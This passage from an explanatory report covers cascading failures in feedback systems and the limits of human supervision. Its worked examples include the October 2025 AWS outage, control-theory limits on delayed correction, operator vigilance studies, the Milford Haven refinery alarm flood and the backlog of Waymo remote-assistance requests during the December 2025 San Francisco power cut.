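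By this arithmetic, the queue becomes dangerous at 50 requests, where the wait reaches the 5 seconds after which clients give up. Isaacs and colleagues used an approximate mathematical model that puts the tipping point at about 40 requests queued and at least 30 waiting to retry. A tipping point below 50 is plausible because some requests take longer than average to process, so some clients give up before the queue reaches 50.

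A queue limit also suits only a particular server speed. If a software update slowed this server from 10 requests a second to 6, a full queue of 35 would take 5.8 seconds to clear, and clients would again give up before the server reached their requests.

Isaacs and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, also ran the 150-request version on real cloud equipment with a dummy service, and it collapsed in much the same way as in the simulation. The proportion of retries after the surge was 20% higher, though, and the researchers were still looking for the reason. They say that service operators get little practical value from such models until tests on the actual system confirm them.

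### How much load is safe

Huang and colleagues give a condition under which a system cannot suffer a metastable failure. Let $C$ be its normal capacity and $w$ the largest factor by which the feedback can multiply the load or divide the capacity. The system will always recover once the trigger has gone if its normal load $L$ satisfies

$$L < \frac{C}{w}$$

For the example server, $C$ is 10 and $w$ is 6, because each request can turn into six. The guaranteed safe load is about 1.7 requests a second, a third of what the server normally receives. If clients could retry without limit, no load would be safe. The condition is conservative, since the server with the shorter queue recovers at 5 requests a second. But it explains how a server that is idle half the time can be vulnerable.

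It also shows that limiting the number of retries per request may not be enough. With one retry each, 5 new requests a second could become 10, which would occupy the whole server and leave no capacity to clear the backlog. A retry budget instead limits retries to a share of total traffic. If clients could add retries worth at most 10% of new requests, the server would receive no more than 5.5 requests a second. A full queue of 150 would drop below 50 in about 22 seconds, after which the server would again answer clients in time. However, some clients would get an error where a retry might have succeeded.

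Another option is throttling, which means admitting fewer requests until the system recovers. Alvaro and colleagues tested this on a busier server that could handle 10 requests a second and received 9.5. Its clients waited 9 seconds and retried three times. After a 200-second surge, the server's queue was still full 600 seconds later. When the researchers reduced arrivals to 8 a second by turning away about one new request in six, the server recovered quickly.

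### Overload or bad scheduling

Isaacs and colleagues define a metastable failure as a "self-sustaining congestive collapse". In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) say this describes the symptoms, and that the underlying fault is a loop between components that are each stable on their own. A client recovers from a lost message by resending it, and a server recovers from a backlog by working through it. When the two interact, the client's retries lengthen the backlog and the backlog causes more retries. The overvoltage relays in Spain formed a similar loop.

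Farahbakhsh and colleagues modelled a server that handles requests in order of arrival, so after a surge it spends much of its time on repeats of requests it has already answered. Giving original requests priority over retries can end this retry storm without turning any clients away. Exponential backoff, in which clients wait longer after each failed attempt, also works in their model but delays answers to some clients.

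They also describe a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, and argue that a definition based on overload would miss it. The incident report is private, so other researchers cannot check the details. The retry model is deliberately simple, with an unlimited queue and clients that never stop retrying. Still, their remedy is useful where a server can tell a retry from a new request. When something other than retries is involved, engineers first have to find the feedback loop.

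### What public incident reports show

Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of incident reports published by cloud providers and smaller companies for metastable failures. The signs they looked for were a temporary trigger, extra work that the system then created for itself, and typical repairs such as drastic cuts in load. They found 21 cases and added one from Twitter, where some of them worked, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. They attribute at least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages in the preceding decade to such failures.

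The published outages lasted from about ten minutes to just over three days. The most common range was 4 to 10 hours, which covered 35% of the outages with a known duration. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as a faulty configuration change or an undetected software bug. About 35% of incidents involved a surge in load, and many incidents had more than one trigger. Retries sustained more than half of the failures, and engineers reduced the load in over 55% of them.

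These percentages describe a small group of outages that were serious enough for companies to write about publicly. Some reports were so vague that the researchers marked the case as only plausible. The survey is therefore good evidence that different organisations suffer the same kind of failure, but it can't show how often that failure happens.

The Twitter case is more detailed and came from internal data. Garbage collection, which frees memory that software no longer needs, sustained the failure. As Huang and colleagues describe it, a planned load test lengthened the queue of jobs. More jobs in memory meant more garbage collection, which slowed the jobs and lengthened the queue further. Load peaked about 48 minutes into the recording, and operators began to reduce it at around 83 minutes. They later cut it to more than 20% below its level before the peak, but garbage collection remained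 unusually busy and the success rate kept falling. The service recovered only after they restarted it.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Just before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in AWS's northern Virginia region could no longer find one of the company's main databases. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that the messaging service Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and thousands of websites went down.

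The database was DynamoDB, which AWS sells to customers and also uses to run many of its other services. Programs find it through DNS, which turns a name into the addresses of machines. AWS automated updates to its DNS records because they change constantly as it adds machines or removes broken ones. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a Planner, which writes plans for directing traffic, and three independent Enactors at separate sites, which apply them. AWS runs three so that updates can continue if one fails.

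The fault needed an unlucky sequence of events:

1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the plan in force, started applying it, and then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional address and replaced the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only at the start.
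4. The second Enactor was by now deleting plans much older than its own. It deleted the old plan that had just come into use.

This removed every machine address from DynamoDB's regional record. It also left the automation in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so people had to repair it by hand. Running three Enactors protected AWS against the loss of one, but it also allowed two to interfere with each other.

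The record became empty at 11:48 p.m., and engineers traced the problem to DNS 50 minutes later. By 1:15 a.m. their temporary fixes had restored some of the internal tools they needed for the recovery. They restored the full address information at 2:25 a.m., and customers could connect again over the next 15 minutes as their computers discarded old DNS records.

By then a separate problem had been building up in EC2, the service that rents out virtual computers. A management system holds a lease, or temporary claim, on each physical server and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. Those checks needed the DynamoDB database. While it was unreachable, the leases slowly expired, and EC2 could not start new virtual computers on servers without a lease. Virtual computers already running were unaffected.

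When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to renew the leases across a very large number of servers. There was so much work that renewals timed out, and the system then queued them for another attempt. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it.

After several other measures failed, engineers throttled incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and began restarting selected management machines. The restarts emptied the machines' queues, so the remaining renewals could finish within the time limit. Every server had a lease by 5:28 a.m.

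The recovery created another backlog. The system that distributes network settings had fallen behind, so some new virtual computers had no working connection for a while after they started. Load balancers, which spread traffic over many machines, checked these computers before their connections worked, so healthy equipment failed one check, passed the next, and repeatedly went in and out of service. The extra activity overloaded the health-checking system, and automatic failover then took working capacity away from customers. Engineers switched off the failover at 9:36 a.m., and the connection errors stopped. They switched it back on at 2:09 p.m.

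| Problem | From | To | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing database address | 11:48 p.m. | 2:25 a.m. | Engineers restored the DNS records |
| Lease renewals timing out | 2:25 a.m. | 5:28 a.m. | Throttling and selective restarts |
| Delayed network settings | 6:21 a.m. | 10:36 a.m. | Engineers reduced the load and the backlog cleared |
| Load balancers losing healthy capacity | 5:30 a.m. | 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switched off automatic failover |

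AWS gives 2:20 p.m. as the end of the event. The disruption therefore lasted 14 and a half hours, although the missing address that started it was restored after about 2 hours 40 minutes.

### Why restoring the database was not enough

The lease failure closely fits the definition of a metastable failure, though AWS does not use the word "metastable" in its account. The trigger was the loss of DynamoDB, and the sustaining effect was the renewals that timed out and went back into the queue. Restoring the database removed the trigger but left the queue. Like the example server with its queue of 150, the management system was then doing work that expired before it could be useful.

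The other problems persisted for different reasons. The DNS record stayed empty because the automation could not repair it, not because of overload. The load balancers had a feedback loop, since failed checks led to more checking, but the delays in network settings that triggered it were still present when engineers intervened. It is unclear from AWS's account whether the loop would have continued after the delays ended.

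The outage happened even though this kind of failure was already known at AWS. Isaacs and colleagues had published their analysis five months earlier, with the stated aim of ruling out metastable failures in any AWS service. They were already advising AWS teams on how to avoid dangerous settings. AWS has not said whether anyone had analysed the lease system in this way.

### Which remedies can work without a person

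A queue limit takes effect as soon as the queue is full, and a retry budget as soon as clients have used it up, so neither depends on a person noticing the problem. Throttling can be just as quick if software applies it when the queue passes a set length, but in October 2025 engineers applied it by hand, nearly two hours after the database had recovered. AWS has since said that it will improve throttling in the systems that distribute EC2's network data, so that they limit incoming work based on queue size. All these measures rely on settings that people chose in advance, and they help only against the overloads those people anticipated. Systems can limit the damage further by dropping their least important work first or by running in independent compartments.

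Parts of the AWS outage needed human diagnosis. A queue limit could not have repaired the deleted DNS plan, because engineers first had to work out why the record was empty. Restarting the lease managers also took judgement, because a restart clears a queue but temporarily removes capacity. In one of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied, restarting the servers of a Cassandra database for maintenance triggered the failure. The rebooted servers had to catch up on missed work while the whole cluster was already short of capacity.

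The failover was an automatic safeguard acting on false readings, and people had to recognise that the "unhealthy" machines were fine. AWS planned to keep failover, but announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, so that a similar mistake would do less harm before anyone understood it.

The company also switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the timing fault, and it is building tests of the lease system's recovery. Its existing tests covered operation at large scale, but a system can pass those and still fail when it has to renew all its leases at once, which never happens in normal operation.

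## How delay sets a limit on control

In the AWS outage, the delayed Enactor did damage by applying a plan that would have been harmless a little earlier. Control engineers have a mathematical theory of how late a correction can be and still help.

Feedback control means repeatedly measuring something, comparing it with a target and acting to reduce the difference. A thermostat does this with room temperature, and a grid control room does it with voltage.

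Supervisory delay is the time from the start of a fault until its correction takes effect, including detection, diagnosis, decision and action. For DynamoDB's missing address, it was more than two and a half hours. Speeding up one stage shortens the delay only by the time saved in that stage. If an operator takes 20 seconds to notice a fault, 15 to diagnose it, 15 to decide and 10 to act, the delay is 60 seconds. An alarm that made detection instant would still leave a delay of 40 seconds.

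### Correcting an old reading

Suppose the water in a shower takes $d$ seconds to travel from the mixer tap to the bather. Let $x(t)$ be the number of degrees by which the water at the mixer is too hot. The bather turns the tap in proportion to the error they feel, which is $d$ seconds old, so the rate of change of the error is

$$x'(t) = -k\,x(t-d)$$

Here $k$ is the strength of the correction. Say the water has been 10 degrees too hot for a while and the delay is 10 seconds. A patient bather with $k = 0.05$ starts by cooling the water at half a degree per second. The error at the mixer is 5 degrees after 10 seconds and 1.25 degrees after 20. The temperature then overshoots the target by less than half a degree and settles.

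An impatient bather with $k = 0.2$ starts by cooling the water at 2 degrees per second. The mixer reaches the right temperature after 5 seconds, but the bather still feels the old hot water and keeps turning the tap. By 15 seconds, the water at the mixer is 15 degrees too cold. Each overcorrection is larger than the last, and at about 34 seconds the water at the mixer is 21 degrees too hot.

The error settles only if

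$$kd < \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.57$$

The patient bather has a $kd$ of 0.5 and the impatient one a $kd$ of 2. At the threshold between them, the error swings without growing or shrinking, as in $x(t) = \sin \omega t$. Its rate of change is $\omega \cos \omega t$. If the delay is a quarter of a cycle, so that $\omega d = \pi/2$, the old reading is $\sin(\omega t - \pi/2) = -\cos \omega t$, and the correction is $k \cos \omega t$. The correction equals the rate of change when $\omega = k$, which gives $kd = \pi/2$. At this threshold the correction is strongest as the error passes through zero, when no correction is needed.

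A longer delay therefore requires a gentler correction. With a ten-minute delay, $k$ would have to stay below about 0.0026, so the bather could remove at most about 0.26% of the felt error each second, though the shower would still settle eventually.

### Faults that grow by themselves

Patience works in the shower because the error stays the same size until somebody changes it. Other faults grow while people are deciding what to do, as the overvoltage did in Spain. The simplest model of such a fault adds a growth term:

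$$x'(t) = a\,x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

Without correction, the fault doubles every $T = \ln 2 / a$ seconds. To outpace this growth, $k$ must be larger than $a$. But $k$ must also be small enough to avoid growing swings, and a longer delay lowers this upper limit. Beyond a certain delay, no value of $k$ meets both requirements.

A short approximation finds this delay. If the fault is changing slowly, its old value is roughly its present value minus the change since then, so $x(t-d) \approx x(t) - d\,x'(t)$. Putting this into the equation and collecting terms gives

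$$(1 - kd)\,x'(t) \approx -(k-a)\,x(t)$$

Since $k$ is larger than $a$, the fault shrinks only if $kd$ is below 1. So $k$ has to lie between $a$ and $1/d$, which is possible only if $ad$ is below 1. The approximation slightly understates how strong the correction can be, but a theorem that the mathematician N. D. Hayes published in 1950 confirms the limit on the delay:

$$d < \frac{1}{a} = \frac{T}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,T$$

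Supervisory delay must therefore stay below about 1.44 doubling times. The table applies the exact condition to a fault that doubles every 10 seconds.

| Supervisory delay | Growth of the fault during the delay | Values of $k$ that work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.15-fold | Between $a$ and 10.7$a$ |
| 5 seconds | 1.4-fold | Between $a$ and 3.9$a$ |
| 10 seconds | 2-fold | Between $a$ and 1.7$a$ |
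| 14 seconds | 2.6-fold | Between $a$ and 1.05$a$ |
| 60 seconds | 64-fold | None |

A fault that doubles every 10 seconds grows to 64 times its original size before an operator with a 60-second delay can respond, and no choice of $k$ will bring it under control. With that delay, the operator could manage only faults that take longer than about 42 seconds to double. The theoretical limit on delay for the 10-second fault is about 14 seconds, but a real operator would need a much shorter delay, because at 14 seconds a correction 5% too strong or slightly too weak would fail.

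The losses of generation in Spain grew from 355 MW to 1,082 MW in 19 seconds, and to at least 2,010 MW one second later. If the growth had been smooth, the doubling time would have been about 12 seconds at first and then about one second. The corresponding limits on delay would have been 17 seconds and less than 2 seconds. The real losses came in jumps, so these figures give only a rough sense of scale.

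An operator who also reacts to how quickly the fault is growing can tolerate a longer delay, but only up to a point. *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants* (Middleton and Miller, 2007) proved that every fixed linear controller has such a limit if the fault grows by itself. "Fixed" means the rule for responding stays the same over time, and "linear" means doubling the error doubles the response. *Lower bounds on the maximum delay margin by analytic interpolation* (Ringh, Karlsson and Lindquist, 2018) gives the limit for a single steadily growing fault as $2/a$, or about 29 seconds in the example. Middleton and Miller caution that the controller they used to approach this limit is not meant for practical use.

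The limit is even lower when a correction makes things worse at first, as restarting an overloaded server can. In the simplest model of this effect, an initial worsening with a time scale of 5 seconds lowers the limit from 29 seconds to 19.

### Systems that are stable when left alone

If a system returns to normal without help, its supervisors can take as long as they like. Middleton and Miller note that a controller that does nothing will "stabilise" such a system at any delay. They also prove that an error that stays constant, like the one in the shower, can be corrected at any delay if the correction is gentle enough.

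Late intervention can still upset a stable system. Suppose an error shrinks by itself at rate $b$ and a supervisor adds a delayed correction:

$$x'(t) = -b\,x(t) - k\,x(t-d)$$

The system is stable at every delay if the strength of the supervisor's correction, $k$, is no larger than the strength of the system's own correction, $b$. If $k$ is larger, a long enough delay can cause growing swings. This is a reason for slow supervisors to intervene gently or to leave a small error alone.

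Whether a system is stable can depend on its current state. For the example server with the long queue, hourly checks by an engineer would have been enough while few requests were waiting, but too late to prevent the collapse once retries kept the queue full. The shorter queue limit was a better remedy than more frequent checks because it kept the server in a state from which it could recover without help.

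### How much information control needs

A controller that acts promptly also needs enough different responses to deal with the disturbances it faces. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby called this the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of distinct possibilities. He helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

Suppose a plant can suffer 12 kinds of fault, its operators have 4 procedures, and any one procedure produces a different outcome for each fault. If only one outcome is acceptable, each procedure can produce it for only one fault, so the operators can handle at most 4 of the 12. In general, with $D$ disturbances and $R$ responses under these conditions, there are at least $D/R$ different outcomes. Operators can lower this minimum only by having more responses.

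The condition about different outcomes matters because a buffer can absorb many disturbances without anyone choosing a response. A clinic's water tank covers a burst main, a pump failure and a closed valve equally well. *The Law of Requisite Variety* criticises the slogan "only variety can destroy variety" for overlooking such effects. Its example is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet usually finds food and avoids poison in a complex environment.

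The right response is useful only if the controller knows when to use it. Ashby argued that a regulator cannot remove more disturbance than its capacity as a communication channel allows. The data-rate theorem makes a similar idea precise for faults that grow over time.

Suppose an engineer knows only that the size of a fault lies in a range 8 units wide. The fault doubles every 10 seconds, and the uncertainty doubles with it, so after 10 seconds the range is 16 units wide. A yes-or-no answer about whether the fault is in the upper half of that range gives the engineer one bit of information and cuts the width back to 8. The engineer therefore needs one bit per doubling time just to stop the uncertainty from growing, and slightly more to reduce it.

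A system may have several unstable modes, meaning independent patterns of behaviour that grow by themselves. If mode $i$ doubles every $T_i$ seconds, the controller must receive information at a rate of

$$R > \sum_i \frac{1}{T_i} \text{ bits per second}$$

Controlling two modes, one that doubles every 10 seconds and one that doubles every 5, requires more than 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 bits per second. Modes that shrink by themselves add nothing to the sum.

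Several groups proved versions of this result. Hespanha, Ortega and Vasudevan, in *Towards the Control of Linear Systems with Minimum Bit-Rate*, found a bit rate above which a noise-free linear system can be stabilised and below which it cannot. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) credits Tatikonda and Mitter with more general versions. It credits the results for noisy systems to Nair and Evans, and to Sahai and Mitter. A noisy channel is harder to handle because corrupted bits may not help in time. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, each unstable mode requires the channel to carry a reliable stream of messages.

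Controlling a single fault that doubles every 10 seconds requires slightly more than one bit of information every 10 seconds. Any dashboard can display that much, so delay is usually a much tighter constraint than data. The required rate grows with the number of independent faults. If 10,000 machines each had an independent fault that doubled every 10 seconds, the controller would need over 1,000 useful bits per second. Extra alarms about one machine would not replace missing information about the others.

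### What feedback costs

*Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 2003) describes a drawback that remains even when a controller works. Gunter Stein, a control engineer who spent much of his career at Honeywell, had presented the argument in a 1989 lecture, partly because he thought his colleagues cared more about mathematical elegance than about the physical dangers of the systems they controlled.

Stein's argument concerns sensitivity, the ratio of a disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. A sensitivity of 0.5 means that feedback halves the effect, and a sensitivity of 2 means that it doubles the effect. Sensitivity depends on how quickly the disturbance varies. A driver can correct for a steady crosswind but may make matters worse by reacting to every gust.

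Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, discovered that designers cannot make sensitivity low everywhere. If $S(\omega)$ is the sensitivity to disturbances of frequency $\omega$, and the system is stable without control, then

$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

The logarithm is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, so the two areas cancel exactly. For a system that is unstable without control, the integral is

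$$\int_0^\infty \ln |S(\omega)|\,d\omega = \pi \sum_i p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the growth rate of each unstable mode, the same quantity as $a$ in the delay equation. The harm now outweighs the help, and the difference increases with the speed of the instability. Both equations hold for every linear controller that stabilises the system, provided the controller and the system respond only up to some finite frequency.

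Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch. Every shovelful of dirt removed from one place lands in a heap somewhere else, and an unstable system starts with extra dirt. Equipment follows commands accurately only up to a certain frequency, which Stein calls the available bandwidth, so the whole heap has to fit below that frequency instead of being spread thinly over an endless range of higher ones.

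If $\Omega$ is the available bandwidth, the lowest sensitivity that a designer can maintain evenly across it is

$$S_{\min} = e^{\pi p/\Omega}$$

Stein uses this to explain why people can balance a long stick on a hand but not a short one. As a stick of length $L$ starts to fall, its tilt grows at a rate of $p = \sqrt{g/L}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. He assumes that people can make accurate corrections up to about two cycles per second. The minimum sensitivity is then about 2.2 for a one-metre stick, 4.2 for a 30-centimetre stick and 12 for a 10-centimetre stick. With the shortest stick, feedback would magnify disturbances twelvefold even if the person made no mistakes.

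### An aeroplane almost too unstable to fly

The X-29 was an American research aeroplane with forward-swept wings. Its designers accepted a slight instability at supersonic speeds because it made the aeroplane more efficient. At lower speeds the lift acted further forward, which made the instability severe. Its growth rate reached 6 per second in some conditions, so a small pitching movement doubled in about 0.12 seconds. Stein compares flying the aeroplane by hand to balancing a one-foot stick, which a pilot could not keep up for long.

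The available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, or a little over six cycles per second. Above that, the fuselage began to bend, and the onboard computers did not sample the sensors often enough. The designers wanted good control up to 3 radians per second. Assuming that sensitivity rises steadily up to that frequency and then stays level, Bode's integral gives a minimum peak of

$$S_{\min} = e^{(6\pi + 3)/40} \approx 1.73$$

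Stein puts the minimum for the unstable aeroplane at about 1.75. A stable aeroplane with the same equipment and target would have had a minimum of 1.08, so nearly all of the penalty came from the instability.

The usual military standard required a phase margin of 45 degrees. Phase margin measures how much more lag a control loop can take before it becomes unstable. Stein's version of the design could reach at most 35 degrees. Several teams failed to find a controller that met the standard, and Stein says they discovered the problem very late because their sophisticated design software hid it. The X-29 flew only because the authorities relaxed the standard. It completed 374 test flights without incident.

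Stein drew from this experience a rule of thumb that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the growth rate. For a fault that doubles every 10 seconds, the control loop would have to follow changes that rise and fall within about 9 seconds. The rule came from aeroplanes, and the factor of ten may not be right for a hospital or a computer network. But it shows that an engineer may demand much more bandwidth than stability alone requires.

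### When the correction has a maximum strength

The equations so far put no limit on the strength of the correction. Real corrections have a maximum, because a pump can move only so much water and a control room can switch in only so many reactors. If the correction can remove at most $U$ units per second, it cannot stop a fault larger than $U/a$, because such a fault grows by more than $U$ units per second.

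Suppose the fault doubles every 10 seconds and the maximum correction is 5 units per second. The point of no return is about 72 units. With a 10-second delay, the operator can stop a fault that starts at just under 36 units, but with a 60-second delay, the fault must start at about 1.1 units or less. Each extra doubling time of delay halves the largest fault that the operator can stop.

Stein considers the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 the most compelling example of ignoring such limits. The reactor was stable at full power, but at low power, more steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which produced more steam. The operating rules therefore prohibited sustained operation below 700 MW of heat.

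On the night of the accident, the reactor was running at 200 MW. Operators had withdrawn so many control rods that only six to eight remained in the core, compared with a required minimum of 30. They had also disabled circuits that could have shut the reactor down automatically. When they began a test and steam built up, the automatic controller inserted all three available banks of rods at full speed, but their effect was too weak and too slow to stop the power from rising. It reached an estimated 100 times the reactor's rated capacity and destroyed the reactor.

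From the final rise, Stein estimates a growth rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, or a doubling time of roughly 0.35 to 0.46 seconds. The X-29's instability was at least three times faster, yet its controller kept the aircraft stable. Stein attributes the difference to the reactor's controller no longer being able to act strongly enough. He calls his interpretation "very simplified" and bases it on a 1986 seminar, so it is better as an illustration of limited control than as a full account of the disaster.

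### What the equations leave out

Prediction can partly compensate for delay. A bather who knows the shower well can turn the tap once by the right amount and wait, instead of reacting to hot water from the old setting. Middleton and Miller's limit applies to a controller that must work at every delay from zero up to the maximum. If the delay is known, a controller designed for it can sometimes do better, as *A closed-loop LTI SISO system with an unstable open-loop plant* reports. Middleton and Miller also note that controllers whose rule changes over time can, in theory, tolerate any delay.

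These methods need a good model of the fault, because the effect of a small error in the model grows along with the fault. Suppose an operator with a 60-second delay believes that a fault doubles every 10 seconds, but it doubles every 9. The operator expects the fault to grow 64-fold during the delay, but it grows about 102-fold. A prediction made at the start of the delay also can't account for a second fault that begins during it.

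The equations are also linear, which is usually reasonable only for small deviations. A real fault may stop growing when it runs out of fuel or components, or it may speed up, as the Spanish losses did. The equations do not cover a shutdown either, because it is not a proportional correction. An operator who arrives after 60 seconds may still be able to switch everything off, if the equipment has survived a fault that has grown 64-fold and can be stopped safely.

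Organisations are harder still to describe with one variable and one delay. Two operators might correct the same error, each with $k = 0.1$ and a delay of 10 seconds. Either of them alone would have a $kd$ of 1, and the error would settle. If neither knows what the other is doing, their combined $kd$ is 2, and they produce the same growing swings as the impatient bather. But the equation leaves out people's ability to notice the swings, talk to each other and agree that one of them should leave the controls alone.

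## What human monitors can and cannot do

A correction that should arrive in time can still come late if the control loop includes a person, because that person may be bored, out of practice or busy with another fault. Psychologists have studied these limits since the 1940s, and their results matter for any safeguard that relies on somebody watching a screen.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating a process can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, including handling faults that nobody foresaw. The operator has to do this after long periods in which the machine did all the routine work.

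Manual skill fades without use. When experienced operators move a plant to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas a novice's output swings around the target. After years of only monitoring, an expert may perform like a novice. Something is also likely to be wrong with the plant when the operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in a similar way. People learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall best what they use often. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. *The oversight paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), an opinion article, applies the same argument to artificial intelligence, saying that people need practice to stay competent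 overseers but AI systems now do the work that gave them that practice.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the plant. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Someone who suddenly has to take over an automated plant has no such picture and can act quickly only on minimal information. Automation can therefore make operators slower to diagnose a fault, even when it helps detect the fault sooner.

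If a computer makes decisions faster than a person and takes more variables into account, nobody can check those decisions as they happen. The operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also mask a fault by compensating for it until the resulting trend is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period each shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. Trainers cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so they have to teach general problem-solving strategies. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work. Bainbridge's paper is a short argument built on other people's studies, and it does not estimate how large these effects are.

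### Watching for something that rarely happens

Bainbridge wrote that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch on a display where very little happens. She cited Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist who began his experiments during the Second World War, when radar operators were missing signals from submarines.

Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in small steps, once a second, for two hours. Twelve times each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer made a double step, and the volunteers had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 25–30% in each half hour after that.

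The decline was quick, but the volunteers still caught more than 70% of the signals at the end, so "impossible" is too strong. Monitoring may be worse in a real control room, where a serious fault might occur once in several years rather than 24 times an hour. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring a system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

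An alarm can detect a problem, but a person still has to respond to it. Researchers have often measured this response time in cars that drive themselves until they meet a situation they cannot handle, then signal the driver to take over. Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 such studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019). Drivers took 2.7 seconds on average to respond, and the averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from about 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds.

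At 100 km/h, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.7 seconds and 550 metres in 20 seconds. Drivers responded sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over once in the same experiment, and when the request to take over included a sound or vibration. They responded later when they were holding a phone or tablet. When the average response time was longer, individual times also varied more, so a system designed for the average driver gives many slower drivers too little time.

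These figures are probably optimistic for other systems. A takeover time ends when the driver first steers, brakes or otherwise takes control, which may be well before the driver understands the situation. Drivers can also see the road as soon as they look up, whereas refinery operators and pilots taking over from an autopilot have to work out the system's condition from instruments.

### Alarm floods

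On 24 July 1994, two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, received far more alarms than they could respond to. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid built up in a vessel and overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare, where the refinery burns off unwanted gas. Nearly five hours after the disturbance began, a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none seriously.

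According to the inquiry by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. That is one every 2.4 seconds. If each operator needed 10 seconds to read an alarm and decide what it meant, the two together could have dealt with 132, fewer than half.

The inquiry found that the plant had too many alarms and had prioritised them poorly. The displays did not help the operators see what was happening overall, and their training had not prepared them for a long upset. The operators had hours in which a clear view of the stuck valve could have changed the outcome, so it would be wrong to blame the explosion on slow reactions.

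Each alarm may have been reasonable when an engineer added it for an isolated fault, but in an upset, one cause can trigger dozens of alarms. Bainbridge had warned eleven years earlier that many flashing red lights would confuse operators, and recommended that software analyse the alarms as well as display them.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Many systems now ask for help only when they need it, which spares people from staring at a quiet screen. One person can then look after several machines. Researchers who study the supervision of robots, including Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University, call this number the fan-out. If a machine can work alone for a time $N$ and each intervention takes a time $I$, then

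$$F = \frac{N}{I} + 1$$

Suppose a delivery robot can run for 60 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 5 minutes. While it runs, the operator has time to help 12 others, so the fan-out is 60/5 + 1 = 13.

With 13 robots, interventions of 5 minutes each fill the operator's whole 65-minute cycle, so the operator can help every robot without delay only if they need help in strict rotation. If requests come at random and interventions vary in length, robots queue. Under the usual assumptions of queueing theory (exponentially distributed times), a robot that needs help waits about 12 minutes on average for the operator, who is still idle about 15% of the time.

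The formula fails badly when all the robots need help at once. If a software fault stops all 13 at noon, the operator doesn't reach the last one until 1 p.m. Changed conditions can also shorten $N$ for every robot. If snow made each robot need help after 10 minutes instead of 60, the operator would still have 13 robots but the fan-out would drop to 3.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had this problem on 20 December 2025. A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, about 130,000 homes and businesses according to Fortune (2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

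Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car's software also requested confirmation from a remote employee that it was safe to go, and the car waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog.

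The company gave California's regulator a fuller account in January. Some traffic lights were out by noon, and for hours the cars handled them without notable trouble, according to Waymo (2026). At about 5 p.m. the requests began to rise far above their usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at intersections, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

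Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car ended up driving on by itself. Not all of the stops were at dark traffic lights, and Waymo says some were due to congestion or the behaviour of other drivers. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stops as cars.

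Even a small share of stuck cars caused serious trouble. According to the SFCTA, people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. Waymo's telephone line for such cases was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and one emergency worker was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

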